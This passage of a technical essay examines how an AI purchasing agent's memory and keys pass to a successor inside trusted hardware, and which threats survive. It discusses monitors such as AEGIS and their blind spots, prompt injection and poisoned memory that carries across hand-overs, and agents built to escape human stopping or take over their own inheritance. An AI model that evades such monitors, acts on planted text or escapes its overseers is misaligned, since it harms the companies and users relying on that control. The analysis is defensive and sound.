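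A lease needs a trusted clock, which not all hardware provides. Wilde and colleagues report that SGX lost its trusted time service in 2020, whereas TDX includes a trusted timer. Even with a perfect clock, an order signed under a valid lease can arrive after the lease expires. For example, the predecessor may check its lease at 13:59, find it valid and sign an order. The operator can then freeze the machine or hold back the message, and deliver the order at 15:00, long after the successor has started work.

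**Fencing numbers.** The receiving service, here a supplier, can close that gap by rejecting orders from an instance that has been replaced. Each time the company's server lets a new instance take over, the server gives it a higher number, such as 42 for the successor if the predecessor had 41. Every order carries its instance's number, and the supplier records the highest one it has received. After receiving an order with 42, it rejects any order with 41, even if the order was delayed or the predecessor still treats its lease as valid. A supplier that has not yet received 42 would still accept 41, so the successor should announce its number to all suppliers before it begins to buy.

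| Method | What ends the old copy's right to act | Effect of a lost message | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-phase hand-over | Protected software on its own machine | After the commit, possibly no running copy | Does not stop copies outside the exchange |
| Lease | The passage of time | A wait until the lease expires | Unreliable clocks, frozen machines and delayed messages |
| Fencing number | The services that receive its requests | The old copy may keep running, but its requests fail | Every service has to check the number |

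The purchasing company could combine these methods, using a two-phase hand-over for planned moves, a lease to recover if machine A crashes, and fencing numbers to reject anything a stray copy sends.

### Enforcement where the agent acts

Two-phase hand-overs and leases depend on each copy following the rules. Current approved code on sound hardware follows them, but a copy may run an older approved version that lacks the check, or somebody may have extracted the signing key through a processor flaw. Whoever holds that key can ignore the lease, skip the register and keep ordering.

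Fencing numbers don't help if the agent writes them itself, because a rogue copy could write 43. The company's server must sign each number together with one instance's public key, and suppliers must stop accepting the old shared key. Even then, suppliers can't distinguish two clones started from the same saved state, because both have the same instance key and the number 42.

To stop clones, the service that carries out the action has to keep count. Suppose every payment goes through the company's bank, which enforces the $40,000 limit and numbers the payments. If two copies both submit payment 1,001, the bank accepts one and rejects the other. The copies cannot spend more than $40,000 in total, no matter how many exist or what each has in its memory. The bank or another shared gateway has to enforce the limit, because a supplier sees only its own orders and cannot tell whether the agent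 has spent the same money elsewhere.

A check on fencing numbers protects only the actions that pass through it. Either copy can still read the company's contracts, use a password to log in to a website that doesn't check fencing numbers, or email a supplier and promise it next year's business.

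## Who releases the agent's memory when the predecessor is gone?

If machine A fails without warning, no predecessor is left to check the successor or send it keys. The encrypted records survive on the operator's disk, but the key that decrypts them was in A's protected memory. The usual remedy is a key service, which stores or can recompute the agent's keys and releases them only to a TEE whose quote meets a release policy (a list of accepted measurements and other conditions).

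### One release, step by step

Suppose the operator starts the purchasing agent's approved program on machine B and attaches the encrypted records.

1. The successor connects to the key service and checks the service's own quote.
2. The service sends a nonce.
3. The successor creates a new key pair and requests a quote with a hash of the nonce and its public key in the report data.
4. The service checks the quote as a predecessor would.
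5. It looks up the successor's measurement in the release policy.
6. It retrieves or computes the agent's keys, encrypts them with the successor's public key and sends them.
7. The successor decrypts the records and checks that they are authentic and current.

Phala's *KMS and Key Delivery* describes a similar sequence for dstack, an open-source framework that runs packaged programs in confidential virtual machines. Calimero Network's *Key Release Flow* includes the nonce. Amazon's key service uses no nonce and accepts evidence up to five minutes old, according to Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2026). During those minutes, the operator can attach the same evidence to a different request but cannot read the encrypted reply.

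Without step 1, the operator could run a fake key service and supply its own key along with invented records. zkSecurity, which audited dstack in 2025, notes that the untrusted host supplies the key service's address. The successor therefore needs another way to recognise the service, such as a public key in its own measured data.

A service can compute keys on demand with a key-derivation function (KDF), which always produces the same key from the same secret and labels. Zhou and Yin, in *Key Management Protocol For Decentralized Root-of-Trust*, propose this formula for the key that encrypts stored data:

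K = KDF(root key, developer, program hash, nonce, "seal", period)

The service then has to protect only the root key, but anyone who steals it can compute every agent's keys. Because the program's hash is an input, a patched agent gets a new key, which cannot decrypt the old records until someone re-encrypts them. zkSecurity found that dstack instead keeps an application's identifier unchanged after an update, so a new version can receive the old keys if the release policy allows it.

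A key service does not normally count copies of an agent. Phala recommends using a key service when several machines need the same keys, so two successors could both qualify to receive them. Preventing this still requires a register or fencing numbers.

### Cloud services, enclave groups and blockchains

The simplest option is the cloud provider's own key service. AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* describes a rule that allows decryption only if the digest of an enclave's image matches the value in the key's policy. Microsoft does something similar for confidential virtual machines on AMD processors. When a machine starts, an attestation service checks its firmware measurements and issues a token, which releases the keys for decrypting the machine's state.

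Trail of Bits shows how people with rights to the customer's account can get around such a rule. The first clause of one sample policy admits any role in the account that has been given permission to use the key, although the policy appears to admit only the account's main user and one enclave. A person with such a role can decrypt the agent's memory without any enclave.

Someone with the right account permissions can also plant false memories. Amazon's ordinary encryption operation does not check attestation, so anyone allowed to use it with the agent's key can encrypt invented records and put them on the disk. The successor would decrypt them without an error, but a Merkle root stored elsewhere would reveal the substitution.

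The company could lock the policy by denying everyone the right to change it. This would also block updates to the agent if the policy names one exact program. Trail of Bits points out that the key's owner could still ask Amazon's support staff to restore the default policy, and no public log would show the change. Amazon insiders might also be able to intercept keys, because the service probably handles the encrypted connection outside its secure hardware. The purchasing company distrusts its cloud operator, so it should not use that operator's key service.

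A group of enclaves can share the job of releasing the agent's memory. Oasis, a blockchain network for confidential programs, runs key managers in SGX enclaves that hold a common master secret. A policy document lists which enclaves may request keys and which may copy the master secret. A set number of people must sign the policy before the key managers accept it.

The key managers need successors too. According to Oasis' *signing key manager policy*, the list of permitted copies lets an old key manager pass its secret to a new version. In Oasis' *Upgrading Key Managers*, the operator stops a node, wipes its local state, upgrades it and waits for the other nodes to send the secret again. This hand-over only works while at least one node with the secret is still running.

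*Dstack* (Zhou, Wang and Yin, 2025) describes two ways for a group of nodes to hold its root key. In the first, every node has a full copy, so one surviving node is enough to restore the service, but one compromised node exposes everything. In the second, the nodes split the key into shares. If any three of five shares can rebuild the key, an attacker with two learns nothing about it, and the group can lose two shares and still recover it.

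People can also hold recovery shares in case every node fails. *TEE service governance and provisioning framework* explains that without such shares a total failure destroys the secret for good, but with them the administrators can meet privately and rebuild it. *Confidential Consortium Framework* (2023) reduces this risk by having members submit their shares to a TEE, which rebuilds the key and decrypts the saved ledger. This framework can restart a service from a single copy of the ledger files, but the latest transactions may be missing.

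A blockchain-governed service also runs in TEEs, but its release policy is in a smart contract, a program that the participants in a blockchain run exactly as written. In dstack, one contract governs the key service and another governs each application. Zhou and colleagues describe how an upgrade works when several people must approve it:

1. The developers publish the new version and submit its hash to the application's contract.
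2. The contract asks the designated people to sign.
3. The blockchain permanently records each signature.
4. Once enough people have signed, the contract adds the new hash to its list.
5. The key service's contract updates its own records to match.
6. The key service reads the change and starts releasing the application's keys to the new version.
7. Machines can now run the new version with access to the old data.

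Phala describes these contracts as optional, so an agent's owner can't tell who controls the agent's keys just from knowing that it runs on dstack.

### Whoever changes the policy appoints the successor

Anyone who can add a measurement to the release policy can approve a program that copies out the agent's memory and signing key. The key service will check that program's quote, find its measurement in the policy and release both. Attestation only confirms that the successor is a program the policy allows, so the people who write the policy decide which programs can become the successor.

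Zhou and Yin describe how a dishonest developer could exploit this. The developer publishes a harmless program, waits until users have entrusted their data to it, and quietly upgrades it to a version that copies the data out. A second upgrade then removes the evidence. Zhou and Yin argue that requiring more signatures does not solve the problem, because users still cannot see the change. They therefore require every change in who may receive keys to begin with a public blockchain transaction.

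| Who controls the policy | How quickly an emergency patch can pass | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | At once | The developer, or a thief with its key, can read the agent's memory |
| User (here, the purchasing company) | As soon as the company has reviewed it | The company loses its control key |
| Several custodians, say four of six | When four have answered | Four collude, or three disappear |
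| Token vote | After the voting period | Someone buys enough votes, or too few people vote |

The purchasing company should control its own agent's policy, with perhaps three managers sharing the power to change it. An agent that holds money for thousands of strangers has no single user who could do this, so custodians or a vote make more sense.

By default, one administrator can change dstack's policy immediately. For real use, Phala's *On-chain Governance Model* recommends five to seven signers from at least two organisations, approval by two-thirds of them, and a delay of 24 to 72 hours before a change takes effect. Lit Protocol's *On-Chain KMS* describes a live service on Phala's system. Lit says it cannot change the list of approved versions alone and that each change is a public transaction.

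A delay lets users object to an upgrade before it does any harm, but this helps only if they can act on their objections. Users who see a suspicious upgrade can withdraw their money within 48 hours, but they can keep the new version from getting what the agent already knows about them only if the current version lets them delete it or the contract gives them a veto.

Phala applies the same delay to removals, even in an emergency. If researchers find a serious flaw on Monday morning, the key service may keep releasing keys to the flawed version until Thursday. A better rule would delay additions and allow quick removals, because a removal does not give anyone new access to the agent's memory. A removal can still stop the agent, so someone who stole the power to remove versions could hold the agent to ransom.

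Removing a version also does not take back keys that a machine already has. In Zhou and Yin's design, the service computes new keys for each period and withholds them from a compromised machine, so the machine can't read later records. An attacker may still have kept everything read before then.

### Agents whose accounts no human could open

Nous Research, an AI developer, dates the release of its agent TEE_HEE to October 29, 2024. The agent posted on X every 30 minutes and had its own Ethereum wallet. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* explains how its makers, who included people from the blockchain research group Flashbots, gave up access to the accounts:

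1. They gave the email address and password to a program running on dstack in an Intel TDX virtual machine. The program confirmed that the email account had no recovery options and changed its password.
2. The program logged in to X and changed the password and linked email address. It removed any phone number, connected apps and other open sessions.
3. The program obtained a quote with the X account's name in the report data. Anyone who had checked the code could conclude from the quote that the program had completed the takeover.

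The program also generated the wallet's private key inside the TEE. The makers could still switch off the machine, and they relied on an outside company, OpenRouter, to run the language model honestly. So the evidence covered control of the accounts, but not which model wrote the posts. The published description also had placeholders instead of the locations of the container and virtual machine images, which would have made the images harder to check.

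Seven days after launch, the TEE_HEE program was to print the account credentials in a log that the administrator could read. The administrator could then take back the account or give it to another agent. The program's exclusive control was therefore meant to last only a week, and any later successor would depend on a human who had seen the password. Nous Research reports no upgrade or restart, so TEE_HEE is evidence that a program can take over an account, but not that it can pass one on safely. The description includes no way to recover the wallet's key, so the wallet's funds might have become inaccessible if the machine had failed.

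Other examples are no better documented on this point. On Spore.fun, launched in 2024, agents in TEEs issue tokens to pay for their computing and start successor agents. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) reports that the descendants came to behave differently from one another, but this provides little evidence about restoring one agent with its old memory. Oasis's *Decentralized Key Management* promotes an agent called WT3, whose keys are managed on the company's network, but gives no record of a restart.

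### Should anyone be able to stop such an agent?

Nous Research and Oasis regard human access to an agent's keys as a defect. Nous Research calls an agent that cannot prove exclusive control of its accounts "just a sophisticated puppet". If the developer can log in, nobody can tell whether the agent or the developer wrote a post, and the developer can take any money that users deposit.

The same protection can leave nobody able to stop or inspect an agent that does harm. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define a self-sovereign agent as an AI system that can pay for and continue its own operation without ongoing human involvement. They distinguish four levels:

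| Level | What the agent can do | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools at a sponsor's expense | The sponsor |
| 2 | Earn enough to cover its costs | The provider that hosts it |
| 3 | Replace its instances faster than others remove them | Changes in its markets or in platforms' rules |
| 4 | Also revise its own methods and code | No single party |

In April 2026, Qu and colleagues wrote that no fully self-sovereign agent existed yet but that such agents were a near-term possibility. They argue that control by cloud providers and governments can make them rarer without ruling them out.

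Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, ask who can intervene when an agent must stop or change. An auditor needs access to the agent's internal state, but a TEE keeps out auditors as well as thieves. Responsibility is also hard to assign, because the chip's manufacturer cannot look inside the TEE, the machine's owner does not know what it is running, and blockchain participants process every valid transaction.

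This worry applies fully only to agents with no single point of control. TEE_HEE ran on one machine that its makers could unplug, and Hu and Rong accept that an agent on an ordinary cloud remains easy to stop. A key service is another point of control. Whoever controls its policy can remove every approved version, so that the agent cannot recover its memory after its next restart. They can also approve a program whose only function is to let an auditor read the records. "No human holds the keys" may therefore mean only that a few people would have to change the list of approved programs before anyone could read the memory. Making that list unchangeable would close this route, but it would also prevent anyone from patching the agent.

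Qu and colleagues suggest that the law should target an agent's money, for example by freezing its funds, and continue to hold the people who deploy or profit from it responsible. They warn that making the agent a legal person could shield those people. Freezing funds is difficult because, as they note, nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet through the blockchain's own rules. Hu and Fangting point to companies at the edges of the system, such as issuers of tokens tied to ordinary currencies, which can freeze the tokens they issued.

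### Building the stop rule into the measured code

An agent can be protected from its operator and still be subject to some control. The developer can write a stop or recovery rule into the agent's program, where the measurement covers it. Before trusting the agent, users can then check, for example, that three of five named custodians can stop it but cannot read its memory or spend its money. TEE_HEE's seven-day release was a crude rule of this kind. Hu and Rong also suggest setting constraints before deployment and ask how to make them credible. Attestation can show that the approved program contains the rule, but whether the rule works depends on several assumptions.

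The operator controls the network, so a dishonest operator could discard the stop order and keep a harmful agent running. It is safer to have the agent stop unless the custodians regularly renew its permission, as with a lease, though this again requires a trustworthy clock.

The rule must also respond to the right event. Antoine (2026), in *The Agent That Owns Itself*, describes ERC-8181, a proposed Ethereum standard under which an agent regularly submits signs of life. If they stop for longer than a set time, a person named in advance can take control. Antoine presents this as a remedy for an agent that starts wasting its funds, but such an agent could keep submitting signs of life and never trigger the takeover. An operator could also cut off a healthy agent so that an accomplice, named in advance, can take control of it. So far, the proposal has only a proof of concept on a test network.

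A recovery rule needs someone trustworthy to apply it. Hu and Fangting explore what happens when an agent's owner dies under an invented standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and an heir. In their scenario, attackers bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead. Later, an agent hires people to pass identity checks and inherits itself through a fictitious owner. The scenario is speculation, not evidence about real agents, but any recovery rule that relies on outside testimony is open to bribery.

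A stop rule stops only the program that contains it. If the model can send its money to another wallet or rent a machine to run a program without the rule, stopping the original achieves little. The measured code must therefore also limit payments and keep the signing key away from the model.

Finally, a stop rule has to survive upgrades. A new version may omit the rule, and the key service will still give that version the old memory if the release policy allows it. Users who rely on the rule therefore need to know who can change the policy, and they need enough warning to leave before a version without the rule takes over.

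## What can still be wrong after every check has passed?

Suppose the purchasing agent has moved to a successor whose quote passed all six checks and whose records match the latest Merkle root, and the predecessor has shut down. The company can still lose money. An attacker may take over the successor an hour after launch, or may have planted text in the agent's memory months before the move. The quote may also have been forged with a key that someone extracted from a genuine processor.

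### Attesting a program's inputs while it runs

A mistake in how a running program handles outside data can let an attacker take control. If the program reserves 10 bytes for an input but accepts 50, the other 40 overwrite whatever comes next in memory, which might be a spending limit. The launch measurement stays the same, so a fresh quote would not reveal the change.

Many earlier runtime attestation methods record the path a program takes through its code and compare it with known good paths. An attacker who changes only the spending limit may leave that path unchanged. In *EXIA*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Huang, Kao and colleagues record the program's inputs instead. The host cannot write to protected memory directly, so they reason that any such attack must begin with an input the user did not intend.

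On AMD SEV-SNP, their system works like this:

1. The host passes each input to a small monitor inside the confidential virtual machine. The monitor has more privileges than the program and the guest operating system.
2. The monitor copies the input into a buffer that the host cannot change, and hashes it.
3. It adds the result to a hash chain, Mᵢ = H(Mᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(eᵢ)), where eᵢ is the *i*-th input.
4. It marks the buffer as fresh. The program reads the input and clears the mark. If the mark is missing, the program stops, because the host may be replaying an old input.
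5. The user receives the program's answer with the latest chain value, computes the same chain from the inputs it sent, and rejects the answer if the two values differ.

The monitor hashes each input before the program reads it, so an attacker who takes over the program with the 40th input cannot remove that input from the chain.

The verifier has to know every input, which is practical for training on a public dataset or for a service with a single user. But the purchasing agent reads emails from dozens of suppliers. The company could route them through its own mail server, keep copies and compute the chain there. It could then detect an operator who altered or inserted a message on the way, but not a supplier who lied, because the supplier's message would reach the agent unaltered.

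Huang and colleagues tried the system on two deliberately vulnerable programs but did not measure a detection rate. The slowdown ranged from 0.06% for generating a cryptographic key to 18.30% for a small image classifier. Training a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on an emulated processor took 0.47% longer. They did not test an agent. Hashing took 1.51 milliseconds per 4 kilobytes on the AMD machine, so hashing the purchasing agent's entire memory would add six to seven minutes. They suggest spreading the hashing over several threads or using special processor instructions.

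### Comparing an agent's actions with its job

A language model can follow a harmful instruction without any memory error, so the program stays intact and only its behaviour is wrong. In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe AEGIS, a system that checks agents' actions on shared supercomputers. They are worried about an agent with valid credentials that obeys text an attacker has left in a data file. Access controls don't stop it, because the user gave it the permissions it uses.

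AEGIS starts from a profile of the job. The profile lists the files the agent may read, the addresses it may contact, the tools it may use and the amount of data it may send. The user can write the profile, start from a template, or have a language model derive it from the description of the task. AEGIS then monitors the job:

1. A probe in the operating system's kernel records when the agent opens, reads or writes a file, connects to the network, sends data or starts a program.
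2. Once a second, software on the machine signs these records and sends them to a central verifier.
3. The verifier compares them with the profile. It also looks for files that one agent writes and another soon reads, because two agents can leak data together while each looks harmless alone.
4. If it finds a violation, AEGIS slows the agent down, removes its access to files, suspends the job, or ends the job and revokes the agent's credentials, depending on severity.

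On a real server, AEGIS detected all four of the researchers' attacks in each of three trials. The median delay was about 500 milliseconds because the researchers launched each attack halfway through the one-second interval. The verifier used less than 0.055% of the processor's time. In stress tests that only opened or read files, the probe made those operations 24% and 28% slower, respectively. AEGIS raised no alarm during 42 harmless actions in six workflows.

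These results are encouraging but narrow, because the same team wrote the attacks and the rules. In a simulation, switching off any one of four specialised checks let exactly one attack through, and a profile that restricted only file paths caught no attacks. An attack that no rule anticipates would presumably also get through. The absence of false alarms in 42 actions is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7%, or about 70 false alarms a day for an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day.

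The attacks sent out between 50 and 519 bytes during the half-second delay before AEGIS detected them. A private signing key can be as short as 32 bytes, so AEGIS could protect most of the purchasing agent's records and still be too late to protect its key. This is another reason for the program to keep the key away from the model.

Li and colleagues assume that the kernel and cluster managers are trustworthy, and ordinary software, rather than the processor, signs the evidence. On machine B, the operator controls the host's kernel, so the company would have to put the probe in the measured kernel of the confidential virtual machine and run the verifier itself. The AEGIS team did not test this arrangement.

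AEGIS ties each profile to one job number, and a successor is a new job. The successor therefore needs the predecessor's profile and running totals. Otherwise each hand-over would probably reset the amount of data the agent is allowed to send.

| Method | What it checks | What the verifier needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch measurement | Code and data at the start | A reference value | Changes after launch |
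| EXIA | Every input | A copy of every input | Harmful text from an expected sender |
| AEGIS | Files, connections and programs started | A profile of the job | Harmful actions that fit the profile |

AEGIS shares a blind spot with TALOS's check of system calls, because an order to a fraudulent supplier can fit the profile.

### Planted text moves with the agent

In March, a supplier sends the purchasing agent a delivery note with an extra line saying that the finance department has exempted the supplier from inspections. The agent summarises the note and saves the exemption as a fact. In June, the agent hashes this record with all the others, signs the root and sends everything to its successor on machine B. The successor's checks pass because its predecessor did write the record.

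Moving memory to a successor can make planted text more dangerous. The predecessor may still have the original note, with its odd last line, in its working text, but the successor inherits only the summary. A newer model may also follow a sentence that the old one ignored. Forough and colleagues count fine-tuned adapters as a form of agent memory, along with the current context, searchable stores and records of past sessions. If the company has trained an adapter on the agent's records, deleting the false exemption from the store will not remove its influence on the adapter's weights.

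There is good evidence that agents act on hostile text. Forough and colleagues cite a test in which over 75% of malicious shell commands ran successfully on agents without a sandbox. They also cite EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw that let a single email make Microsoft Copilot leak sensitive data without any action by the user. In the controlled tests of AEGIS, all four attacks hijacked the agent. But these figures mostly concern text that takes effect at once. Text stored in memory takes effect only if the agent saves it, retrieves it in the right situation and then acts on it, so the success rates may be quite different. Ouyang and Hou's test of MemLineage covered stored memory, and signatures and Merkle proofs stopped only one of three poisoning methods.

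One defence is to give every record a provenance label showing who supplied the information. The agent's measured program should attach the label when the text arrives, because an attacker might persuade the model to write a false one. A summary should get the label of its least trusted source. If the agent combines a manager's approval with a supplier's email, the result counts as supplier text. The program can then refuse to let supplier text change a bank account, an inspection rule or a spending limit, whatever the model concludes from it. The predecessor must include the labels when it hashes the records, or the operator could swap them.

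Labels that link each record to its sources, as those in Ravindran's format do, also help with cleanup. If the company discovers the false delivery note in July, it can trace every summary and decision that depended on it. Labels don't help if a trusted source is dishonest or if someone has stolen a manager's password.

The company could also review the memory before the successor imports it. At ten seconds per record, reading all 1,048,576 would take one person about 2,900 hours, so the review has to be selective. It should focus on records that change what the agent may do, such as exemptions, approvals and bank details, many of which staff can compare with the company's own accounts. The successor can start work in the meantime if its program prevents doubtful records from being used to authorise anything.

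### What does an attested safety filter prove?

An automatic filter could screen every record, and a quote could prove to the successor that the filter had done so. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built this kind of proof for agents' answers in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. They consider a developer who advertises a safety filter and runs the agent on a remote machine, but does not want to publish the agent's design.

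The developer loads an open-source program containing the filter into a TEE, which measures it. That program then loads the private agent, which the measurement does not cover. The program passes the agent's answers through the filter and requests a quote whose report data contains a hash of the question and answer. A user who has the open-source program can compute its expected measurement and check that the filter handled that answer.

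Verification caught all 10 attempts to alter the filter's code, all 100 attempts to alter the quote, and all 100 attempts to alter the answer. Running inside the TEE made the agent and its filters 25% to 38% slower, and each quote took another 98 milliseconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for an ordinary server that could run the same agent.

Jin and colleagues insist that nobody should present this as a proof of safety. Llama Guard 3, one of the filters they used, caught only 54% of the unsafe messages in their test, and 41% of the messages it flagged were harmless. A dishonest developer can download the same filter and try different wordings until a harmful answer passes. The unmeasured agent might also run commands inside the enclave and bypass the filter. Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer supply only prompts, not executable code.

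Their own set-up has another gap. The measured program sent messages to Llama Guard through an outside provider, OpenRouter, so the attestation quote covers the request but not the model that judged the message.

In a hand-over, the predecessor could prove that its program had screened every record before saving it. A separate quote for each record would take about 28 hours, but one quote over the Merkle root covers them all in a tenth of a second. If the filter, Llama Guard, performed as it did on the test messages, it would miss nearly half of the harmful records and flag 11% of the harmless ones, or about 115,000. It would probably do worse here, because it is designed to detect unsafe content, and a false inspection exemption contains nothing that looks unsafe. The proof would be most useful to an outsider, such as an insurer, who doubts that the company screened anything.

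### Forged quotes from genuine chips

In 2025, three research projects defeated protected hardware with a cheap device that sits between a memory module and its slot on the motherboard.

The Hacker News (2025) reported that the Battering RAM attack works on Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP in machines with DDR4 memory. Its device behaves normally at first and later redirects memory addresses, so the attacker can corrupt protected data or replay old data. KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work, says the device costs less than 50 euros. WireTap only observes encrypted data on its way to memory. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that it needs less than $1,000 of second-hand electronics and yields an SGX machine's attestation key. Intel acknowledges that both attacks can be used against SGX attestation keys.

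*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the second approach to DDR5, the memory in newer servers, and to Intel TDX. The paper explains that server processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so repeated patterns in the encrypted traffic can give away a secret. Intel's earlier design for personal computers did not have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, compared with a terabyte now.

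The attacker needs physical access to the machine and control of its operating system, access the operator of machine B already has. Previous work put the equipment cost at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with tweezers and a soldering iron. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the attack as taking three minutes.

The team took a fully updated Intel machine and extracted the key that certifies its quotes. With that key, they could sign quotes with any contents on any computer, even one without a TEE. Such a quote passes all six of the predecessor's checks because its certificates are genuine and unrevoked, and the forger fills in everything else, including the hash that ties the quote to the connection.

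They also presented a GPU's evidence from another computer as their own. Omega guards against this by including a hash of the GPU's evidence in the processor's quote, but that fails once the attacker can forge the quote. The researchers' test applications used dstack, the framework that Phala's key service supports, and passed attestation while running unprotected. An attacker could therefore use a forged quote to obtain an agent's memory from a key service as easily as from a predecessor.

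The manufacturers do not regard any of this as a failure of their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has also indicated that a microcode update cannot change how current processors encrypt memory. The manufacturers' position is reasonable for customers who trust the provider's buildings and staff and mainly fear remote intruders, but it leaves the purchasing company exposed to the party it distrusts.

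### Reading an agent's prompts from outside

An operator may not need to tamper with the hardware to extract data from a protected virtual machine. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) used only software on the host to recover users' prompts from a language model inside an Intel TDX virtual machine, without decrypting its memory. The host can temporarily block the guest's access to a page of memory, a function Intel provides for memory management and migration, and then see when the guest tries to use that page. Small differences in timing reveal which parts of the page are in the processor's cache.

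This is enough to read text because a program called a tokenizer looks up each word or part of a word in a large table before the language model receives it. The table's layout is public, so anyone who can see which locations the tokenizer reads can work out the words. From a single recording of memory accesses, the reconstructed prompts were on average 91.5% similar to the originals for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3. A protected GPU does not prevent this, because the tokenizer runs on the main processor. All three generations of Intel server processor in the study were affected.

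A successor that runs its own model would be especially exposed at startup, when it has to run its whole working text through the tokenizer to rebuild its model cache. The operator could then record the agent's instructions, recent conversation and tool results all at once, and every attestation quote would still be correct.

*TDXRay* (2026) reports that Intel says software inside the TEE can prevent such attacks if developers follow its guidance on side channels, while AMD classes the techniques as known and out of scope. Intel's answer is correct, but it depends on developers installing the defences. Hornetz and colleagues built one such defence, a tokenizer whose memory accesses look the same whatever the text. It covers Llama 3.2's full vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and they found the slowdown acceptable. The company can make this tokenizer part of the approved program, so that the measurement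 shows whether the successor has it. Other code that handles secrets, such as a search index, may need similar treatment.

### Patches and revocation lists

Intel repairs security flaws in its protected hardware through a procedure called TCB recovery. The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that a TEE's security depends on. Intel releases a fix, along with new verification data that mark older versions as out of date. After operators install the fix, their machines' quotes show the new version. A verifier with the new data can reject any machine that lacks the fix.

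By default, however, verifiers receive the new data a year late. Scott_R_Intel explains in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes* that Intel publishes an "early" set immediately and a "standard" set 12 months later. A verifier that does not specify a set gets the standard one. According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, the data of February 10, 2026 become standard on February 10, 2027. These data require the TDX module versions that fix the migration flaws Swidowski and colleagues found. In December 2026, a predecessor that relied on the defaults would still accept a machine with those flaws.

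Intel's practical reason for such a grace period is that services relying on attestation might have to turn away a large share of their users if unpatched machines became "out of date" overnight. In a hand-over, though, waiting a few days for a patched machine does far less harm than choosing a bad one.

Beekman (2025) warned in *Act now* that an operator could leave updates uninstalled for 12 months without the customer being able to tell. Beekman's employer, Fortanix, sells attestation products, but Intel's own dates support the point. Since April 2025, Intel has published signed numbers that distinguish old data sets from new ones. The purchasing company's verifier should request the early data, check the number and set its own minimum versions. Good operators can meet a strict rule. *TDX Security Update 2026.08.11* (2026) reports that Flashbots had dealt with two TDX flaws on all its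 affected systems before the public learned of them.

If an attacker already has a machine's key, Intel must revoke that machine's certificate. The TEE.fail team built a bot that issued forged quotes with a genuine key. Intel added the key to its revocation lists and asked verifiers to fetch lists issued after November 9, 2025, 12 days after its announcement about the attack. The verification tool that came with the bot used an older, saved list and kept accepting the forgeries. A predecessor would do the same if the operator withheld new lists.

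Intel could revoke this key because the researchers had made the forgeries public. But a thief who wants one agent's memory needs only one forged quote, which only the predecessor has to see.

### One false successor receives everything

In a hand-over, the predecessor gathers the agent's whole memory, encrypts it for the recipient and sends it. An attacker who forges a single attestation quote therefore gets 1,048,576 records and the signing key without attacking machine A. Breaking into an ordinary server, by contrast, exposes only what the attacker can find before someone notices.

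Secret is a network that runs confidential programs on a blockchain, and all its validators hold the same master key inside SGX enclaves. Chuang and colleagues extracted one node's private key and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's confidential data. They point out that they could instead have used a forged quote to pass off an attacker's machine as genuine. Such a quote would deceive an agent's predecessor in the same way.

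Once the company discovers the theft, it can replace the signing key and tell suppliers to reject the old one. Intel can revoke the certificate to prevent another forgery. But the attacker will already have read the price lists, contracts and bank details. The predecessor will also have erased its own keys, so if the company has no backup, the attacker may hold the only readable copy of the agent's memory.

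A false successor can later act as the predecessor in another handover. It can add invented approvals to the memory, then pass that memory to a real successor on sound hardware, whose attestation quotes will be genuine. A consistency proof does not detect the invented approvals because it protects only the older records.

Each move is another chance for the agent to land on a compromised machine. If one machine in a hundred were compromised, an agent that moved to a randomly chosen machine every month would have about an 11% chance of landing on at least one of them within a year. The 1% is only an assumption, and a hostile operator would not choose machines at random.

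### Known locations, two manufacturers and smaller transfers

Chuang and colleagues report that after TEE.fail, some blockchain projects began checking that a machine is in a secure cloud facility, or accepting only specific processors known to be in safe places. This defends well against a stranger who buys a server and attacks it at home, because a key taken from that server would belong to a processor that is not on the list. It does little against the purchasing company's cloud operator, who has access to the building and whose processors would be on the list. The company would need someone else to guard the hardware, for example on its own premises or at a data centre that the cloud operator does not run.

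The company could also require hardware from two manufacturers. It could split the signing key between an Intel machine and an AMD machine, using a signature scheme that requires both to take part and never gives either the whole key. A firmware flaw in one manufacturer's product would then not be enough to forge an order. TEE.fail weakens this argument because similar equipment worked against both manufacturers' chips. An operator that runs both machines would have to carry out two cheap attacks instead of one, so using two different operators would add more security than using two brands of chip.

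Splitting is much less effective for memory. The agent's model has to read a record unencrypted on some machine, and an attacker who has compromised that machine can read it too.

A simpler precaution is to send less at once. The successor can generate its own signing key, which the company certifies, so the old key never has to be sent. The company's server can hold the keys to older records and release them in batches as the successor needs them. If an order requires 200 records and the agent places 20 orders a day, it needs 4,000 records a day, so the company could set the limit at 5,000. A false successor discovered after a week would then have about 3% of the memory. The limit would be a problem for an agent that searches its memory by meaning, because building a private index requires reading every record, which would take about seven months at that rate. The company would have to build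 the index on its own machines or accept exposing part of the data to a search service outside the TEE.

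## Is the successor the same agent?

Suppose that nobody has attacked the hand-over, and that the company replaces the agent's language model at the same time. The successor has the old records and permission to place orders, but a different model now chooses the suppliers. Whether it is still the same agent depends on what "same" means. The company can test at least six meanings:

- Same code: the program's measurement equals the predecessor's.
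- Same weights: the hashes of the model's weights match.
- Same memory history: the successor's log contains everything in the predecessor's log, in the same order.
- Same keys: the successor can sign with the predecessor's key.
- Same behaviour: on a fixed set of tasks, the two agents differ no more than two runs of the predecessor would.
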